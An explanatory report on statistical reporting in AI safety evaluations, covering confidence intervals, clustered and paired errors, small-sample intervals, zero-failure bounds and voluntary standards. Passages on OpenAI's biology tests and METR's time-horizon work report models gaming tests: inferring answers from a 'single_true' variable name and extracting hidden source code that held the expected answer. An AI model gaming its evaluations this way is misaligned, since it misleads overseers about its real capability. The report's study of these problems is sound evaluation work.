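# How AI developers report uncertainty and effect sizes in safety evaluations, and whether voluntary standards change it

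## What a safety evaluation reports and why a bare score is not enough

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a document that describes the model and the tests they ran on it. They call it a model card, a system card or a safety card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such documents, calls them all "model reports". According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), researchers proposed the model card in 2018 to document a single machine learning model, and Meta later formalised the system card, arguing that risk arises in the whole product, including its data. Some reports now run to hundreds of pages. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report, as the commentator Mowshowitz notes in his review of both, *Gemini 4 Argon*.

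Much of a model report covers safety evaluations, which test whether a model has a dangerous capability or behaves harmfully. A capability test might ask the model virology questions, and a behaviour test might count how often it refuses disguised dangerous requests.

Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "High" for biological and chemical capability and "Critical" for cybersecurity, two levels in the company's own framework, and the company matched its safeguards to those ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and released it with the biological safeguards it had already applied to two earlier models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier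 AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

The developer therefore writes the report, runs many of the tests, sets the thresholds and makes the decision. Outside testers contribute some results. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra. But most people who depend on the findings have only the report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists what they use it for: decisions about deploying a model, regulatory assessments and scientific claims about what models can do. It also notes that poor reporting harms these readers, not the people who ran the tests.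 McCaslin and colleagues add that governments need the evidence to avoid too much caution as well as too little.

### One invented score

Suppose a report contains this sentence: "The model scored 79% on 33 questions; experts scored 70%." A hurried reader of this invented result will conclude that the model beats the experts.

This test has 33 items, meaning individual questions or tasks. The model got 26 right, three more than the 23 that correspond to the expert score of 70%.

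Those 33 questions stand in for a much larger class, such as all the laboratory problems on which a would-be weapon maker might want help, and a different 33 from the same class would have produced a different score. The standard error, here about seven percentage points, measures how far scores would typically spread if someone repeated the measurement on new samples. A confidence interval turns that spread into a range. If someone repeated the measurement many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

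*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. ISED describes this as the range of scores to expect from a new set of similar questions. That description is adequate but slightly too generous, because the score on a new set would also vary by chance and would fall outside the range more than one time in twenty. For 26 correct answers out of 33, a standard calculation gives an interval of roughly 62% to 89%, and the experts' 70% is well within it.

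The experts' figure is uncertain too. In an example answer that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to show developers good reporting, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The interval extends about ten points on either side of the average, even with a panel that many developers would find expensive to recruit. If the invented 70% came from four people, it could be off by considerably more.

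ISED then compares a model that scores 83 with one that scores 87 and warns that, since their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer the second. This is a sound check on hasty rankings, but overlap is only a rough test. Two models that answer the same questions can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap, because comparing them question by question removes the chance variation they share.

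Scores also vary because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. Averaging ten runs, each a complete pass through the benchmark, gives a steadier score on these 33 items but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 33. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to consider reporting the best run alongside the average, because a single dangerous answer can do harm. In their illustration, a model averages 47.3% and reaches 68.8% in its best run.

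### Significance and size

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time when the true difference is zero. Effect size is how large the difference is, whatever its cause. In the invented result, it is nine percentage points.

A difference between two scores can be statistically significant without mattering in practice, or the reverse. A nine-point gap on a 33-question test could matter, but it is not statistically significant. A one-point gap between two models on a 20,000-question test would be significant, but too small to justify changing a safeguard.

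The opposite mistake, reading "not significantly better than experts" as "no better than experts", is more dangerous in safety work. An interval reaching up to 89% is compatible with a model 19 points above the experts' 70%. A small test will nearly always fail to find a significant difference, so a developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by asking fewer questions. Similar wording appears in real reports. OpenAI writes that, in tests with image inputs, Astra generally improved on its predecessor and "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". How reassuring that is depends on the size of the drop and the number of test cases.

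### What the experts and the model were each allowed to do

The experts' 70% is a human baseline, the score of people on the same test. Four biological tests in OpenAI's report on Astra show how much the comparison depends on who those people were and on how the developer treats questions the model declines to answer.

| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
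|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists) | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% (the experts' most common answer to each question) | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 scientists) | 48.44% | 63.46% |

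In three of the tests the bar is a strong individual expert's score, and in the third row it is the result of a kind of vote, which usually scores higher than most of the voters. The average expert scored 22.1% on the virology test, so a developer that compared its model with the average would have set the bar well below 31%. The 80th percentile of twelve people depends on the scores of two or three of them.

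The last two columns matter even more. OpenAI reasons that a model trained to refuse may know the answer, so its adjusted score counts refusals as successes to give a conservative upper bound. On the test of tacit knowledge (hands-on know-how that rarely reaches print), Astra's plain score is well below the experts' and its adjusted score is above it. The two scores differ by 16 of the 60 questions. Astra exceeds the threshold on three of the four tests with the adjustment and on two without it. OpenAI cites the count of three when it explains why it treats the model as High. A report that gave only "63.33%, experts 80%" would have been accurate but misleading.

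Refusals are part of the wider problem of elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and other effort that testers use to bring out a model's full capability. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions. The same model scores 63.7% with additional scaffolding (software around the model that helps it work through a task), larger resource limits and the best of five attempts. Someone determined to misuse a model would go beyond the standard conditions, so OpenAI calls its own evaluations a lower bound on what the model might do. Human baselines also need elicitation, because tired or badly paid experts score low and make the model look more dangerous than it is.

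### Whether the difference matters for risk

Even if the nine points were real, a government could not tell from them whether the model makes an attack more likely. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 60% on a benchmark. Without a point of comparison, nobody can tell what that score means for real-world risk. They ask developers to state which scores would count as evidence that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

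Outside readers complain about this gap. Mowshowitz found Google's 217 pages frustrating because he often met scores and "had no way to tell what they meant". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he reviewed a later Anthropic report and agreed with the company that its model had not crossed the second threshold for biological risk, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. He is one commentator, but his question is a fair one to ask about any threshold that a developer both sets and applies.

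An uplift study can get nearer to real risk by comparing how well people do a task with the model and without it. The people without it normally keep ordinary tools, such as internet search, and researchers often assign participants to the two groups at random. The effect size is the difference between the groups' results, which is close to what a policymaker wants to know, namely how much the model adds. A question-and-answer benchmark measures what the model knows, which a novice may fail to use. OpenAI acknowledges that uplift studies are stronger evidence when it writes that further uplift studies in the laboratory may change its conclusion about Astra.

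### Good reporting of a poor test

A report can include all these details even if the test behind it is bad. McCaslin and colleagues state that a model report can satisfy their standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", provided that it contains what an outside reviewer needs to discover the flaws. They warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

OpenAI's report on Astra has two clear examples, both from tests the company has since decided to retire. In the first, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The testers did not tell the model how many true binders there were, but some interim versions inferred it from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". In the second, the model designed DNA sequences to attract particular proteins, and another AI system, trained to predict such binding,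 graded the designs. Astra beat a freely available design program in 11.27% of cases. More items would have narrowed the uncertainty around that figure, but the grader's errors would have remained, so the figure would have been no closer to a measurement of binding in a real cell. OpenAI concedes that a model might even improve its score by imitating those errors.

Such cases lack what ISED calls construct validity, which means that a test measures what it claims to measure. A confidence interval cannot supply it. Reporting can reveal that it is missing, as it did here, and this is a large part of the case for detailed reports, since readers of a vague report cannot tell a good test from a poor one. Even a benchmark's name can mislead. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to a score that an outside organisation reported for one subset of one version of that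 benchmark.

### Recommendations without compulsion

Researchers and government bodies have responded by writing reporting standards, which list what a model report should contain. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemical and biological benchmarks, lists an uncertainty measure for each score among the items to report. Most of these standards are voluntary. ISED "proposes" that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals, but it does not penalize developers that ignore the proposal. Under a legal duty, an authority can demand the information and punish a company for withholding it.

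A developer can endorse a voluntary standard without adhering to it. Endorsement is a statement by a developer, a journal or a government that it backs a standard. Adherence is the share of the standard's applicable items that a given report satisfies, and measuring it requires reading the report. McCaslin and colleagues do this by awarding one point for each criterion a report satisfies, half a point for partial satisfaction and nothing otherwise. A company could endorse a list of 20 items and publish a report that satisfies eight, while another could satisfy 15 without ever having mentioned the list. Helping to draft a standard is separate from both endorsement and adherence. Staff of frontier AI companies were among the 23 experts who commented on STREAM, but this does not commit their employers to anything. General claims of rigour also need to be checked against the reports. McCaslin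 and colleagues quote OpenAI and Anthropic as saying that they treat safety as a science, and on the same page complain that model reports frequently omit basic details of method.

Finding out whether voluntary standards change what developers publish requires comparing reports from before and after a standard appeared, because a count of endorsements cannot settle the question. Even a clear improvement might owe more to new laws, critics or a developer's own statisticians than to the standard. McCaslin and colleagues are hopeful because they think reporting standards benefited clinical medicine and machine learning. Reuel and colleagues are less hopeful about any scheme that asks evaluators to fill in another form, and say that few people have adopted this kind of documentation in the past.

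## How the uncertainty of a benchmark score is calculated

The formulas for the uncertainty of a score come from experimental statistics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapted them to language models. Miller works at Anthropic, whose summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), is a starting point for readers without statistical training.

### Questions as a sample

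Miller assumes that the questions in a benchmark are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions, which the summary calls a "question universe". The benchmark score is an estimate of the model's average score across that population.

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ questions, the model's score on question $i$ is $s_i$, and the average of these scores is $\bar{s}$. The standard error is

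$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

The sum measures how far the individual scores lie from their average. If every answer is simply right (1) or wrong (0), the formula reduces, almost exactly, to

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

Miller uses the central limit theorem to turn the standard error (SE) into a confidence interval. According to the theorem, the average of many independent draws follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, whatever the individual draws look like. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the 95% interval is $\bar{s} \pm 1.96 \times SE$.

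For the invented model that answered 26 of 33 questions correctly, $\bar{s}$ is 0.788 and the standard error is √(0.788 × 0.212 / 33), or 0.071. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.139, so the interval runs from about 65% to 93%. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions, in this case 132. Miller asks developers to print the number of questions and the standard error beside every score so readers can do this calculation themselves.

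### Questions that come in groups

The formula requires independent questions, which many benchmarks don't have. A reading test may have ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. Similarly, fifty rewordings of one dangerous request in a safety test provide less information than fifty unrelated requests would.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data of this kind. Let $d_{i,c}$ be the distance between the score on question $i$ in group $c$ and the average $\bar{s}$, positive if the score is above the average and negative if it is below. Then

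$$SE_{clustered}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{\text{pairs }i,j\text{ in }c} d_{i,c}\,d_{j,c}}$$

The added term multiplies the scores' distances from the average for each pair of questions $i$ and $j$ within a group, then sums the products. The products are mostly positive if the model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, which increases the standard error. They roughly cancel out if the answers in a group are unrelated. Suppose 33 questions come in 11 groups of three. In the extreme case where the model always gets a whole group right or wrong, the test amounts to 11 observations, and the standard error for a score near 79% is about 12 points instead of seven.

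The correction can be large on real data. Miller calculated the standard error with and without it for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions fall into 588 groups, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Readers can't work out the size of the correction from the number of groups, so the developer has to calculate it.

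### Several answers to the same question

A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Miller therefore splits each score into two parts, $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the average score the model would get on question $i$ over endless attempts and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one attempt. If the tester collects $K$ answers to every question and averages them, the squared standard error of the overall score is

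$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and $E[\sigma_i^2]$ is the variance between attempts at the same question, averaged across questions. More attempts per question shrink only the term that contains $K$. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $E[\sigma_i^2]$ is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds.

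When a tester runs 33 questions ten times, Miller's method is to average the ten answers to each question and then calculate the standard error from the 33 averages. Entering 330 into the formula would be a mistake because it would treat repeated answers to the same question as independent observations. Biologists make the same mistake with laboratory samples. *Error bars in experimental biology* (Cumming, Fidler and Vaux, 2007) gives the example of someone who measures the tails of one mutant mouse and one normal mouse twenty times each. The measurements will be very precise, but each group has only one independent observation, so they can't show whether the mutation affects tail length.

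Miller also warns against lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier scores. This changes the behaviour being tested. It can also turn a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right. Variation between attempts then becomes variation between questions, which repeating the questions cannot remove. In one of his examples, this triples the smallest achievable variance.

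### Two models on the same questions

If two developers publish scores and standard errors separately, a reader can test the difference with $SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$. When both models answered the same questions, this wastes information, because models tend to find the same questions hard. The paired version takes account of that:

$$SE_{paired}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks, so the gain in precision is substantial, and it requires no additional data.

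Suppose a second model answers 23 of the 33 questions correctly, scoring nine percentage points lower than the first. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 10.7 points and the interval runs from −12 to +30. With pairing, if the correlation between the two models' question scores is 0.5, the standard error falls to 7.6 points and the interval runs from −6 to +24. Even if the first model correctly answered every question the second did, plus three more, the paired interval would still extend just below zero, because the test has so few questions.

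Miller compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three benchmarks. Dreadnought wins two of them, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5. But both of Dreadnought's intervals include zero, while Galleon's win comes from 5,000 questions and has an interval of +1.2 to +3.8, so a reader who counted wins would choose the wrong model. Outsiders can't calculate the paired interval from two average scores, so Miller asks developers to publish the differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

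### How many questions a comparison needs

A developer can estimate before running a test whether it has any chance of finding the difference that matters. Statisticians call this power analysis. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The smallest difference worth detecting is $\delta$. The tester accepts a probability $\alpha$ of reporting a difference where none exists, usually 5%, and $\beta$ of missing a true difference of size $\delta$, often 20%. Those choices give $z$ values of 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. The term $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the true gap between the models. Each $\sigma^2$ is a model's variance between attempts at the same question, averaged over all questions, and each $K$ is the number of answers that model gives per question.

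In Miller's example, a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models whose scores don't vary between attempts. Miller sets $\omega^2$ to 1/9, gets 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But he assumes scores that are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5, which give an $\omega^2$ of 1/12, so about 727 questions are enough. His advice still holds, because scores on most real tests do vary between attempts. With the corrected $\omega^2$, his figure of 1/6 for each model's variance between attempts, and one answer per question, the formula gives about 3,600 questions.

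Under the same assumptions, a 33-question test with one answer per question has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 31 points. Unlimited answers per question would lower that minimum to about 14 points.

### Small benchmarks and the normal approximation

The central limit theorem holds for large samples, so Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept Miller's approach for benchmarks with thousands of questions but argue against it for those with fewer than a few hundred. Many demanding tests are that small because it is expensive to have experts write and check the questions. One set of 510 annotated legal contracts, for example, cost about two million dollars. Developers who report a larger benchmark's results by category also end up with small samples. FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, had about 300 problems in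 23 categories when Bowyer and colleagues wrote, and some categories had fewer than three. The four biological tests in OpenAI's report on Astra are also small, with 60 to 322 questions each.

The simple formula's weakness is that it calculates the standard error from the observed score, while the spread of results depends on the unknown true accuracy. For 26 correct answers out of 33, or 79%, the normal interval includes a true accuracy of 92%. But a model with that accuracy would have a standard error of only 4.7 points on this test, so a score of 79% would be 2.8 standard errors below its true accuracy, which is very unlikely. The interval leaves out a true accuracy of 63%, even though the standard error would then be 8.4 points and a score of 79% would be less than two standard errors away.

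The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, corrects this by including every true accuracy for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error separately for each candidate. With $z = 1.96$, the result is

$$\frac{\bar{s}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the invented model, this gives about 62% to 89%, which is nearly as wide as the normal interval but three or four points lower.

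On a test of dangerous capability, the normal interval can make a model look safer than the evidence supports. If a model solves only 7 of 33 tasks, the normal interval runs from 7% to 35%, while the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 38%. The normal interval also fails for scores near 0% or 100%. A score of 30 out of 33 produces an upper limit above 100%, and a perfect score or a score of zero produces an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results, on a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

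A simulation measured how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. It drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each it generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. With 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions the method did worse. The bootstrap, which re-draws the observed results thousands of times and takes the spread of the averages, also fell short. It can't help much on small tests because it has only the same few answers to draw from.

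The Wilson interval did well, as did a Bayesian method that starts by treating every true accuracy as equally likely and then updates on the results. After 26 right and 7 wrong answers, the updated distribution is beta with parameters 27 and 8, and its middle 95% runs from about 62% to 89%. Given the starting assumption, this "credible interval" has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy. Most people wrongly believe the same of a confidence interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees coverage of at least 95% but is usually wider than necessary. For these results, it runs from about 61% to 91%.

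The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian method's coverage was still generally at least as good as the normal method's. The Wilson interval doesn't need this assumption, so it is easier to defend for a single score on independent questions.

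The case for Bayesian methods is stronger for grouped questions and paired comparisons. Miller's clustered standard error also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups had the right coverage at every test size. In paired comparisons with few questions, every non-Bayesian method tested had coverage well below the intended level.

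With 100 questions, the simple formula's interval misses the true score one time in 13 instead of one in 20. That is a minor error, and a developer may make a far larger one by ignoring the grouping of questions. With ten or twenty questions, the formula is unusable. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of questions at which it becomes safe, and point out that the better methods take a line or two of code and perform no worse on large tests.

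### This benchmark or questions like it

All these intervals describe the model's accuracy on the wider population of questions, but some readers only want to know its accuracy on the questions in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions similar to them "generalized accuracy".

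The two need different intervals because they have different sources of error. If only these 33 questions matter, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, so Miller's $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ term drops out and only variation between attempts remains. The table shows the resulting 95% margins for 33 questions, again assuming that the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Answers per question | Margin for these 33 questions | Margin for similar questions |
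|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±14 points | ±17 points |
| 10 | ±4 points | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±1 point | ±10 points |

A developer that ran the test 100 times could truthfully report a margin of one point, but a reader who applied that margin to the model's general ability would underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of ten. A developer can't calculate the narrower margin from a single run, because that requires more than one answer to the same question to measure how much the answers vary.

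Measuring accuracy on the fixed benchmark is reasonable for checking whether an update has broken anything. A government worried about misuse needs the wider interval, because attackers won't limit themselves to the benchmark's 33 questions. NIST notes in *New Report*, its announcement of the publication, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It lets evaluators choose between the two measures and asks them to state which one they mean.

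Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI model $m$ has an ability $a_m$, each question $i$ has a difficulty $d_i$, and the probability $p$ of a correct answer depends on the difference between them, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a_m-d_i$. The analyst estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution.

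The study applied this approach to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy hardly differed from plain averages, but the intervals were narrower. The simple average with its usual standard error gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty is distributed. Analysts can check some of these against the data, but a developer that uses such a statistical model has more to disclose.

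The method also provides information that an average score doesn't. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to which questions the models found difficult. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models did consistently well on some table questions and consistently badly on others, but on the logic task they were more likely to answer the same question differently on each attempt. This difference matters for dangerous capabilities because a user who can try again will eventually get the right answer from an inconsistent model.

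### Bars of one standard error

Charts of benchmark results often show uncertainty as a bar through each score. Many of these bars extend one standard error in each direction. In large samples, such bars include the true value about 68% of the time, because about 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its centre. Coverage is lower in very small samples, and *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* puts it at only 58% for three observations.

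This would mislead readers about the invented model. A bar of one standard error around its 79% score runs from 72% to 86%, which excludes the experts' score of 70%, but the 95% interval includes it.

Cumming and colleagues recommend doubling a standard-error bar by eye to get a rough 95% interval, provided there are at least ten observations. They also give rules for comparing two independent results. If the gap between two standard-error bars is about as long as one arm of a bar, the P value is about 0.05, the usual limit for statistical significance. If the bars just touch, P is about 0.16, which most researchers wouldn't call evidence of a difference. Bars that show 95% intervals can overlap by half an arm when P is about 0.05, and when they just touch, P is about 0.01.

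Belia and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals to move two averages on a screen until they were just significantly different. The answers of 473 respondents suggested that many didn't adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars, or appreciate that it matters whether the two averages come from independent groups or from repeated measurements of the same group. Comparisons of AI models on a shared benchmark are repeated measurements in this sense, so neither kind of bar, drawn around each score separately, correctly shows whether the scores differ significantly.

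Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, applies these findings to AI developers' charts, which often leave error bars unlabelled. In his example, GPT-5.5 appears to be the clear winner because its error bar doesn't overlap the others, but the bars do overlap when their length is doubled. He acknowledges in a footnote that this overlap doesn't prove a tie. He proposes error bars that fade gradually towards the 99% and 99.9% limits, so that readers stop treating the end of a bar as a sharp cutoff. For comparing two models, a simpler solution is to plot the paired difference with its 95% confidence interval.

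### Uncertainty outside the interval

The intervals so far don't account for choices about how to score each answer. Astra's plain score on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge has a Wilson interval of about 51% to 74%. Counting refusals as correct raises the score to 90%, a larger change than sampling error could plausibly produce.

A larger example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the results of about 230 tasks, mostly in software:

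$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains in a March technical note that its intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. This method accounts for the grouping of the tasks, and the intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Adding tasks narrows the intervals; when METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

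The bootstrap leaves out other sources of uncertainty. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The March note suggests that correcting for errors in task length might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. When the note's author changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better. Removing a few odd failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve steeper. He found that most reasonable alternatives gave estimates within the published intervals, and he judged the selection of tasks to be the main source of uncertainty. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is partly because the intervals are so wide. One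 of the original time-horizon paper's main authors wrote in a January 2026 METR post that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the way cheating was scored mattered more than all of this. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). That interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, almost seven times the upper limit of the first interval.

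There is a case for each way of scoring runs in which the model cheats. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but scoring the run as a failure may understate what the model could do if it tried honestly. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would have overestimated how much METR knew, even though the interval was calculated correctly. On its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it considers none of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, for its view that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

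## What a test with no failures can support

Many safety tests end without a single failure. A developer sends a model hundreds of harmful requests, the model refuses them all, and the model report gives a harm rate of 0%. Readers need to know how high the true rate could be. The usual standard error, √(s̄(1−s̄)/n), doesn't help, because it is zero whenever the observed rate is zero, whether the test had five prompts or 5,000.

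The bootstrap also fails, because resampling a set of zeros produces only zeros, giving an interval from zero to zero. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that such an interval is "not evidence of zero population uncertainty".

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives harmful answers at a true rate $p$ and the attempts are independent. The probability of seeing no harmful answer in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

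$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model has no failures in a test, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound gives an upper limit on its failure rate. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of no failures. The bound is exact because it doesn't rely on the normal approximation. For example, AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the bound is 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174. A single harmful answer would raise it to 0.91%.

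The bound is roughly $3/n$, because $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$ and $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$ when $p$ is small. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 0.58% for 520 prompts.

The rule comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or serious complications. In the published series it examined, no patient had lost a limb or died because of a major blood vessel injury, but the upper limits on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that did not occur in trials.

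Developers should state whether their bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which raises the upper limit for 520 prompts to 0.71%. The bound is also a worst case rather than an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such cautious figures in later calculations can backfire, and prefers a full probability distribution that includes existing knowledge. The result then depends on the prior, the assumption made before testing about which harm rates are likely. Treating every harm rate as equally likely gives an upper limit of 0.57% for the 520 refusals, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives 0.37%.

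Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 gives margins of error for most of its safety scores, but not for scores of exactly 0% or 100%. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm on claude.ai, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 94% of the time (± 7%). Its predecessor, Fable 5, did so 100% of the time, with no margin given. If the table's margins are 95% intervals, the others for these two models are consistent with about 50 independent conversations per model. With no failures in 50 conversations, Fable 5's true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%, so the table is weak evidence that it performs better than Fable 5.1.

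### Groups of related prompts

These bounds assume independent prompts, so they are too low when a test contains many rewordings of the same request. Statisticians approximate the loss of information with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of prompts in a group, and $\rho$, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Anthropic's new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If $\rho$ were 0.1, its 160 conversations would count as 160/1.9, or 84 independent ones. If $\rho$ were 1, they would count as only 16, and the upper bound after a test with no failures would be 17%, compared with 1.9% if all 160 were independent.

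Correlations vary widely in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The 2,400 answers therefore gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within these groups was about 0.9, so each group gave little more information than one question.

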